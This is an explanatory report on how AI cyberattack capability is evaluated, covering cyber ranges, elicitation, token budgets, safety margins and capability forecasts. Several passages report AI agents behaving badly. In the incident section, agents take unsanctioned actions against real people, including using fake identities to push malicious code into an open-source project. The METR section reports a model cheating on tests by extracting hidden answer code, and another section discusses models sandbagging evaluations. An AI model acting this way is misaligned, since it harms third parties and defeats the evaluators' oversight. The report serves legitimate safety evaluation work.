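AISI has tested cyber capabilities since 2023, first by questioning models in chat and then with capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). It adapted public CTFs at first and later built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public CTFs lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The CTFs were also becoming too easy. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

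AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network with four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

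Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished the range but completed 16 steps on average, which was half the work. It was true that Opus 4.6 could not complete the range, but it might still have been very useful to an attacker who could do the other half.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In a chained test, an early obstacle can hide what the model could have done later, unless evaluators also start some runs partway through.

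Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Anyone who had taken the first failure as proof of inability would soon have had to withdraw the claim.

AISI treats range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks when it compares models, because there are fewer scenarios. When a model fails on a range, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan, as The Decoder notes. The difference matters because a human partner or better agent software could do the planning.

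These two ranges also lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* says the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, helped review the security design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its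 machines. The model had to recover the stored password data of the research section's main administrator. It started with a network connection but no login details, and received the objective but no instructions on how to reach it.

Two OpenAI models managed this every time they had a full run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
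| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even the higher median cost is well within the $1,000 budget that the template gives its non-expert.

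AISI had not planted a way in, unlike in The Last Ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds, second-hand, that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the objective. This makes the successes more impressive. If every model had failed, though, the result would have been almost meaningless, because there might have been no way in at all. The two Astra models showed that there was one, at least in the network as AISI actually configured it.

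A router error in that configuration let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, so they began further inside than AISI had intended. AISI published this along with several other caveats, which the next table compares with the conditions of a real attack. The right-hand column is a judgement, because AISI's results do not show how much each condition mattered.

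| Condition of the test | Likely effect on success, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team to watch or respond | Raises it |
| Extra access through the router error | Raises it |
| Some Windows protections off, and only patches from before September 2026 | Raises it |
| Developer's safeguards off | Raises it compared with the public version, but an inability claim requires this condition |
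| Small network, entirely on the company's own premises | Unclear, because there is less to search but also less that can be badly secured |
| No real users to deceive and no neglected old systems | Probably lowers it |
| No internet access and no human steering the model | Lowers it |

AISI also regards the results as a minimum, because better agent software or larger budgets could improve them. The errors are therefore in both directions, and nobody can combine them into a single correction. The absence of a security team could easily matter more than all the other errors combined. The next version of Zero Energy will have starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should at least show how much the extra access helped.

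The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is more relevant to inability claims, because a developer could have claimed from that result alone that the model cannot take over a hardened corporate network. Yet the same model had achieved the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's comparison with open-weight models. The NCSC also thinks that Zero Energy may be better secured than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A model that fails there may still be able to break into many ordinary firms.

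Tests of single skills had given little warning of how far apart these models would be on a long task. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on short, separate network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On the long task, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did.

Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later found that the same model took over AISI's own hardened network in every completed run. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened" and the router error may have helped the model. But a developer who copied Irregular's sentence into a safety case would have needed to say exactly which targets it covered.

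### What security practitioners doubt

Practitioners have good reasons to doubt that success in a range would carry over to a real company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's scores support the doubt about evasion. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding a way through Zero Energy, but the two were almost level on Irregular's evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%. The newer model may therefore not be much better at staying hidden, despite the advance AISI measured.

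Attackers would also have to gain initial access, which AISI acknowledges is a further barrier. Defenders can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave this out, and they want evaluations with active defenders who can detect and counter the model.

Tests with defenders would make successes more convincing but failures harder to use in a safety case. Sperisen and colleagues note that the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill. A model that loses to an excellent security team may still beat an average one, or succeed against a firm that has no security team. Evaluators who want evidence of inability should therefore keep the undefended ranges as well, and match any defenders to the weakest target that the claim covers.

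XBOW's testers called Mythos Preview a major advance, but found that access to a running system often matters more for finding vulnerabilities than access to its source code. Many vulnerabilities appear only when individually secure parts interact or are badly configured. Performance fell more when the testers removed the live system than when they removed the code, even on tasks where the flaw lay entirely in the code. This reliance on a live system is a limitation of the model, but it also means that a test that supplies only source code could seriously underestimate what the model can do.

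The sceptics are mostly right about what success on a cyber range doesn't prove. But their doubts don't help a developer much, because the developer has the burden of proof. Haigh himself thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

### When agents reached real systems

A few events in 2026 give a rough check on these tests. In July, AISI allowed agents internet access while comparing two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* found that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

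That person refused, and AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted. This supports the practitioners, because the attack was stopped by a human defender of the kind the ranges lack. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. However, the agents were trying to solve a range, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to believe they could not do so within the rules. Ten runs under these conditions cannot show how often real attacks would succeed.

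They do show that the original test was too narrow. AISI had set a technical challenge, but the agents tried to deceive people. One agent also left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, although runs are normally scored as if they were separate. Similarly, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on the progress that a different model had left in the target system.

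In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI said in August that Astra had not been involved. OpenAI had assessed its previous models as High, the level below Critical, so a model that falls short of the top threshold can evidently still breach a real target.

The most direct evidence that skills shown on cyber ranges carry over to real systems comes from an experiment in which AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in one. For less than £150, one model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The task resembled the multi-step problems on the ranges, but this is only one case, and conditions favoured the model because there was a real flaw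 to find and presumably no security team to avoid.

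## How much capability can an evaluation miss?

Even on perfectly realistic tasks, a model's score depends on how the evaluators set the model up. If an attacker finds a better set-up, the model is more dangerous than the safety case describes. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations, and argue that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulation to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

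### How scores on one benchmark rose from 29% to 95%

*InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform at high-school level. The tasks stopped being a serious test of leading models in 2024, although *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) still uses them for small models that run locally. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research compared their result with those of three earlier teams.

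| Team | Published | Tasks solved | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode team | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools | September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade Research | December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

These four scores are not directly comparable. The original team tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, and Palisade combined two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Palisade also left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Its 81 successes are 95% of the 85 tasks it kept, but only 81% of the full 100, which is much closer to EnIGMA's 72%.

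Palisade's tests of a single model are more informative. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt per task and the original agent software, which allowed ten actions and showed the model only its last five actions and up to 500 characters of each result. Ten attempts per task raised the total to 43. Palisade then wrote new agent software that showed the model its full history, had it plan and write out its reasoning, and allowed 30 actions. With this software and five attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks without help from o1-preview. An evaluator who stopped at the first result would have reported a success rate of 31%, when a few weeks of fairly ordinary engineering could raise it to 93%.

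The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because the team improved the agent by studying its failures on the same tasks used for the final score. Some answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those came so quickly that the tasks may have been easy. Leaked answers can hardly explain the whole rise from 26 to 79, since both set-ups used the same model, with the same training data.

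Palisade's result shows that DeepMind's 29% score for Gemini 1.0 was weak evidence of inability, because a similarly low score for GPT-4o depended mostly on the set-up. It doesn't show how well Gemini 1.0 could have done with better software.

### What each lever does to a score

Evaluators can change the prompts, the tools, the agent software, the number of attempts, the token budget or the model itself. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that compares the gains from elicitation to those from training with five to twenty times more computing power.

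Small differences in a prompt can hide a model's ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A prompt can also supply general facts the model lacks, such as today's date or how its tools work. If the model refuses a task on ethical grounds, the test records a failure even though the model might have been able to do it.

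Tools can do work that models do badly, such as long calculations. Turtayev and colleagues noticed which programs their agent tried to use and installed the missing ones. Without the added programs, the finished agent solved 78 tasks instead of 81.

Agent software controls the model's input and turns its replies into actions. When Turtayev and colleagues switched off a feature that made GPT-4o reply in a fixed format, it solved 73 tasks instead of 81. Its knowledge of hacking hadn't changed, but it presumably wrote more commands and answers that the software couldn't use. Turtayev and colleagues also cite earlier work by Project Zero, Google's security research team, which redesigned the agent for two of Meta's hacking tests and raised the scores from 5% to 100% and from 24% to 76%.

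More attempts help with tasks that a model solves only some of the time, but not with tasks that it can never solve in a given set-up. With the original InterCode-CTF software, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 53 with ten.

The token budget limits how long the model can work. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the model was close to finishing.

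Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can remove refusals, teach the model to use its agent software properly, or bring out skills that no known prompt does. An attacker can fine-tune the model only with a copy of the weights or through a fine-tuning service from the developer. Whether evaluators need to include fine-tuning therefore depends on how the developer releases the model and how well it protects the weights.

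### What an attacker could buy for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and divided 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They assumed the attacker had no worked solutions or stronger model to learn from. In one attempt with up to 20 rounds of interaction, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average.

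Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. This would put it above 81%. Wei and colleagues tried five methods:

- making more attempts;
- allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs;
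- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

Rewriting the prompt worked best within this budget and needed only one extra step per attempt. Fine-tuning for five passes over just 33 successful runs improved results on unseen tasks, whatever the number of attempts. After ten passes, the model did better on its first attempt at the development tasks, but its solutions were more alike, so further attempts added less.

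Hacking suits this sort of improvement because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked. A model can therefore learn from its own successes without a teacher. Attackers also have a financial reason to keep paying for attempts.

The 40% figure comes from comparing a single attempt with a method that allows several. This comparison is reasonable if the attacker can start again from the same position, for example when analysing a program on their own computer. It is much less reasonable for a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found that small budgets improved results far less when the attacker had only one chance. The test set was also small, so each task accounted for almost three percentage points of the score.

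Even so, $36 is a small part of the $1,000 budget of the non-expert attacker in the safety case template. Wei and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier benchmarks and evaluations, including reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some allowed many attempts (30 in Anthropic's case), but none let the model rewrite its prompt, train on its successes or redesign its workflow.

### How success grows with the token budget

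Evaluators used to have good reason to set small token budgets, because larger ones rarely changed the result. Models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens didn't get them further. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this began to change with models released around November 2025. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds of interaction. AISI also gave the models a tool that compressed their earlier work so they could keep track of more of it.

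Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To illustrate, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over five points per doubling. If the pattern held, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens, though the pattern must eventually end because success rates can't exceed 100%.

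An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The template's non-expert could therefore pay for about 100 average runs. Evaluators have much higher total costs because they must run many tasks several times each, so an attacker with one target may be able to spend more on it than the evaluators spent on any one task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect in terms of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the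 simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still completing more steps on that range as its token use approached the limit of 100 million, so even that limit may not have been high enough. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. A lower bound can support a warning that a model is dangerous, but an inability claim needs an upper bound.

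The right token budget also depends on the purpose of the test. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits one series of tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. AISI says these results understate what the models can do, so a developer shouldn't use them to argue inability. Reusing last year's budget is also risky, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens.

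Larger budgets did not help on a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest when a model can check its own work, as it often can in hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeated submissions improved results across the five non-cyber benchmarks in its main experiment. In the cyber tests it drew on, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, so some of the measured gain may depend on feedback that an attacker would not always get.

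McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. Low-budget results help show what attackers with little money could do, and high-budget results are more relevant to well-resourced groups. A safety case could plot performance against budget and mark the budget of each attacker in its risk models on the curve.

Irregular suggests another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit if the aim is to avoid waste. It may be too small to support an inability claim, because a state with millions of dollars to spend on one operation may accept a higher cost per success.

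### Good practice in elicitation

In its elicitation protocol, AISI asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test answers from leaking into development work, and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. It also asks them to fix glaring failures and try prompting techniques that might help.

METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests AI models, wrote more detailed guidelines. It recommends that evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks and then measure its performance on a separate test set. Without this separation, they may tune the agent to particular tasks and learn little about how it would do on others. This can lead them to overestimate or underestimate its capability, because an agent that fits the development tasks too closely may do worse on new ones.

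METR also asks evaluators to find out why each run failed, and to treat the causes differently.

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Agent software cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development set |
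| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it as a failure after a reasonable attempt on the development set |

Counting a spurious failure as a success may overstate what the model can do, but this is the safer error in an inability argument. The line between spurious and real failures isn't always clear. METR counts some failures as real even though better software might fix them, if that software would take a lot of work to find or build. A "real" failure is therefore one with no obvious remedy, which doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability.

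Under the guidelines, evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure on the development set and met one of two further conditions. They must either have addressed all the other major kinds of failure, or have addressed the five most important causes and found that new ones are appearing. Some limit is necessary in practice, but the second condition lets evaluators stop while new problems remain. They should report in the safety case which condition they met.

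An outside reviewer can then read the step-by-step transcripts of the runs. For each failure, METR wants a short account of what happened, so that the reviewer can judge whether the evaluators gave up too easily. It also wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests this declaration by trying to do better. The teams that worked on InterCode-CTF unintentionally did something similar, and each of the last two reported a much higher score than the team before it.

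METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Separating development tasks from test tasks is standard in machine learning, but the failure categories and the stopping rule had less support.

### Why a plateau is weak evidence of a limit

A plateau in an evaluation's score shows only that more work on the methods already tried would add little. Another method may still raise the score. Under the safety case template, however, developers can justify stopping by arguing that they improved the set-up until further work brought almost no gain.

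Wei and colleagues found that repeating the same attempt brought smaller and smaller gains, which could have suggested that performance was nearing a limit. But rewriting the prompt between attempts gave better results than repetition, so an evaluator who had tried only repetition would have underestimated the limit. Wei and colleagues still recommend, as a minimum, increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the gains run out, and showing that this has happened.

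The test itself can also create a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or the number of actions, or poor handling of a long history, can make performance level off. A larger token budget would then make no difference until the evaluators removed that obstacle. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so their results don't show the most that the models could do.

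A plateau is better evidence when evaluators have tried several different methods, especially if a second, independent team reaches about the same level. It also helps if the transcripts show real mistakes rather than refusals or faulty software. These findings make a large, easily found improvement less likely, but they don't prove that no better method exists.

### When the model hides what it can do

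Even when evaluators do their work well, a model may score below its ability because it is sandbagging. Its developer could have trained it to fail particular tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. The model might also underperform without its developer intending it, for example if it had learned that poor results on dangerous tasks make its release more likely.

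Methods for finding hidden abilities are hard to test because evaluators don't normally know what is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the stronger performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

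Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually recovered the hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one group of problems also unlocked the ability on others, and could even unlock abilities behind a different password. Poor demonstrations gave worse results, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often recover most of the ability, but only if it started from good enough demonstrations.

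These results support using fine-tuning in an inability argument, particularly for attacks that human experts can demonstrate. The support is weaker for attacks that nobody knows how to carry out. Reinforcement learning does not require expert demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. If a model never tries the right approach, training cannot reinforce it, and a capable model might avoid that approach on purpose.

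The experiments also tested an easier problem than the one that worries safety researchers. The models were small, none of the tasks was a cyberattack, and the models were not trained to resist fine-tuning. The researchers had also mostly created the locks by fine-tuning, which might make them easier to remove by fine-tuning. They partly checked this by training some models from scratch with the locks in place, and found broadly similar results.

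Even successful fine-tuning leaves part of the elicitation gap unmeasured, because it doesn't show what the model could do with better tools or agent software. Evaluators therefore have to combine methods. METR suggests testing the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it can find an ability the model is known to have. If the procedure misses that ability, its failure to find one in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

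Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging more practical because a model must distinguish tests from ordinary use to underperform only on tests. But a model that recognises a test may instead try just as hard or harder. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's written reasoning, which helps evaluators look for signs of deliberate failure as long as models write such intentions down. METR therefore considers it good practice that OpenAI avoids training against this reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

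### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The main difficulty in METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

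METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
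| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, because the estimate is beyond the reliable range |

The lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest, nearly seven working weeks, would put it far ahead of both.

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may have taken an easier route. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

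It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test could not have supported it.

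METR's usual method would be harder to defend in a test of hacking ability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the set task, but it has also found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. Scoring the run only as a failure could understate the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A cyber inability case should therefore report such runs separately, show how the score changes under each way of scoring them, and count the break-in itself as evidence of capability.

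## How long does an inability claim stay valid?

A developer relies on a test result for months after the evaluation. Meanwhile, people may find better ways to use the same model, and attackers may acquire new tools, pick new targets or combine the model with other systems. The developer may also apply the old safety case to a successor model. Any of these changes can make the inability claim false, but they happen at different speeds, so a forecast of one is a poor guide to the others.

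### Better ways to use the same model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can improve. It puts very different enhancements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing power C gets a higher score on a test once it has a new tool. If a model without the tool would have needed computing power C′ in training to reach that score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the tool raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

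Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. In one case, a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on factual and arithmetic questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Improving such a model is therefore affordable for many people who could never train one.

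These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often confined to one subject, and the tests they summarised covered maths, general knowledge and programming, not hacking. Researchers also tend to publish techniques that worked, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is.

AISI has since measured the effect of one enhancement, a larger token budget, on cyber tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased one recent model's 80% time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

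Neither source gives a rate of improvement over time. Both compare weaker and stronger set-ups, but neither tracks how much capability outsiders get from one released model over a year. If evaluators use the larger budget, their test already includes the sixfold gain. They still have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, for which there are no measurements. A weak model may gain less from such methods, since Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements often start to work only once models are large enough.

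### The same model in a changed world

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable because, as AISI points out, more people can afford larger token budgets when the price per token falls. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model with public weights. If a more capable model became that cheap, the non-expert in the safety case template could buy about 840 runs with their $1,000 budget instead of 12.

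New combinations of systems are harder to anticipate. If a model loses track of long plans, a second model that plans well could make up for it, and that second model may be released only after the first one's safety case is complete.

Some changes make a model less dangerous. In December 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours and to replace old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. If most did so, a given model would succeed less often. But a developer can't count on this, because attackers can look for the organisations that didn't follow the advice.

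Better alternatives also reduce a model's uplift. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, one more model adds little to what they can do, even though the total danger has grown. A developer should state whether its claim is about what a person can do with the model or what the person gains over other tools available at the time, because the second claim can remain true after the first becomes false.

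### Safety margins in numbers

A safety margin accounts for the expected gains by making the pass mark stricter. Suppose the developer judges a model dangerous once it can complete 8-hour tasks, and thinks later methods may multiply the task length it can manage by a factor g. The model must then test below 8/g hours, which is 4 hours if g is 2.

The factors can multiply. If evaluators had used the small token budget and wanted to allow for the sixfold gain that AISI found, the limit would be 80 minutes. If they also thought that better agent software might double the length again, the limit would fall to 40 minutes, assuming the two gains are independent. Researchers have combined enhancements successfully, but Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear how much total improvement combined enhancements could provide.

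The danger level and the test result must also use the same success rate. A model that completes 2-hour tasks 80% of the time can complete longer ones 50% of the time, and an attacker who can retry may accept the lower rate. A developer who sets the danger level at 50% reliability but reports the 80% figure unknowingly overstates the safety margin.

Choosing g is the hardest part. A developer can measure how far its own set-up falls short of the best known methods, and correct for this or improve the set-up. The allowance for unknown methods is a guess, and with a larger allowance the claim is safer but fewer models pass. With the larger token budget, AISI's estimate for the leading models was already about 14 hours, so those models would exceed an 8-hour danger level whatever the margin.

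### When an old case covers a new model

Successor models improve for the additional reason that developers train them further. AISI estimates a doubling time for this improvement by fitting an exponential curve to the 80% time horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

AISI's estimate of d was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026, both with the small token budget. AISI later found that the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling would double about every 2.9 months (4.7/1.6), though this is only an illustration, since the two trends cover different periods. The table shows how low a model would have to test today for a successor on the trend to stay below 8 hours.

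| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Limit today, if the case is reused after 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Limit today, if the case is reused after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours | 2.8 times | 2.8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours | 5.9 times | 1.4 hours |
| 2.9 months (illustration) | 4.2 times | 1.9 hours | 18 times | 0.5 hours |

If a model tests at 4 hours today and the developer reuses its safety case for a successor six months later, the 8-month trend puts the successor at 6.7 hours, which is within the limit. The 4.7-month trend puts it at 9.7 hours, which exceeds it. AISI's two estimates were only three months apart, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the old case still holds.

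The trend is measured across a series of new models, so it doesn't measure how fast one fixed model improves after release. A developer who applied the 4.7-month figure to a released model would include gains from training that the model never had.

Individual successors can also depart from the trend. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released that September, on complete attack workflows. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59% between the two models. On the easiest of Irregular's tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real products, it rose from 14% to 63%. Nobody can convert these percentages into task lengths, but a developer who had waited for a six-month review would have missed the whole change.

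AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Multiplying an old score by a growth factor therefore can't show which skills have improved, so a successor needs its own tests. A new version released under an old name needs them too. The second version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a cyber range that the first had failed, so a safety case should identify the exact version that evaluators tested.

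### How the forecasts of 2026 failed

In April 2026, soon after AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, but a developer who wants to reuse a safety case has to extrapolate from some trend, and AISI's was one of the few published for cyber capabilities.

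AISI had checked how much the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows only that the past models were consistent with each other, and the next two models did not fit the same pattern.

AISI could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, because the test suite had become too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget.

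Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that simulates a hardened company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI had kept revising its forecasts upwards during the year, but progress was still faster than predicted.

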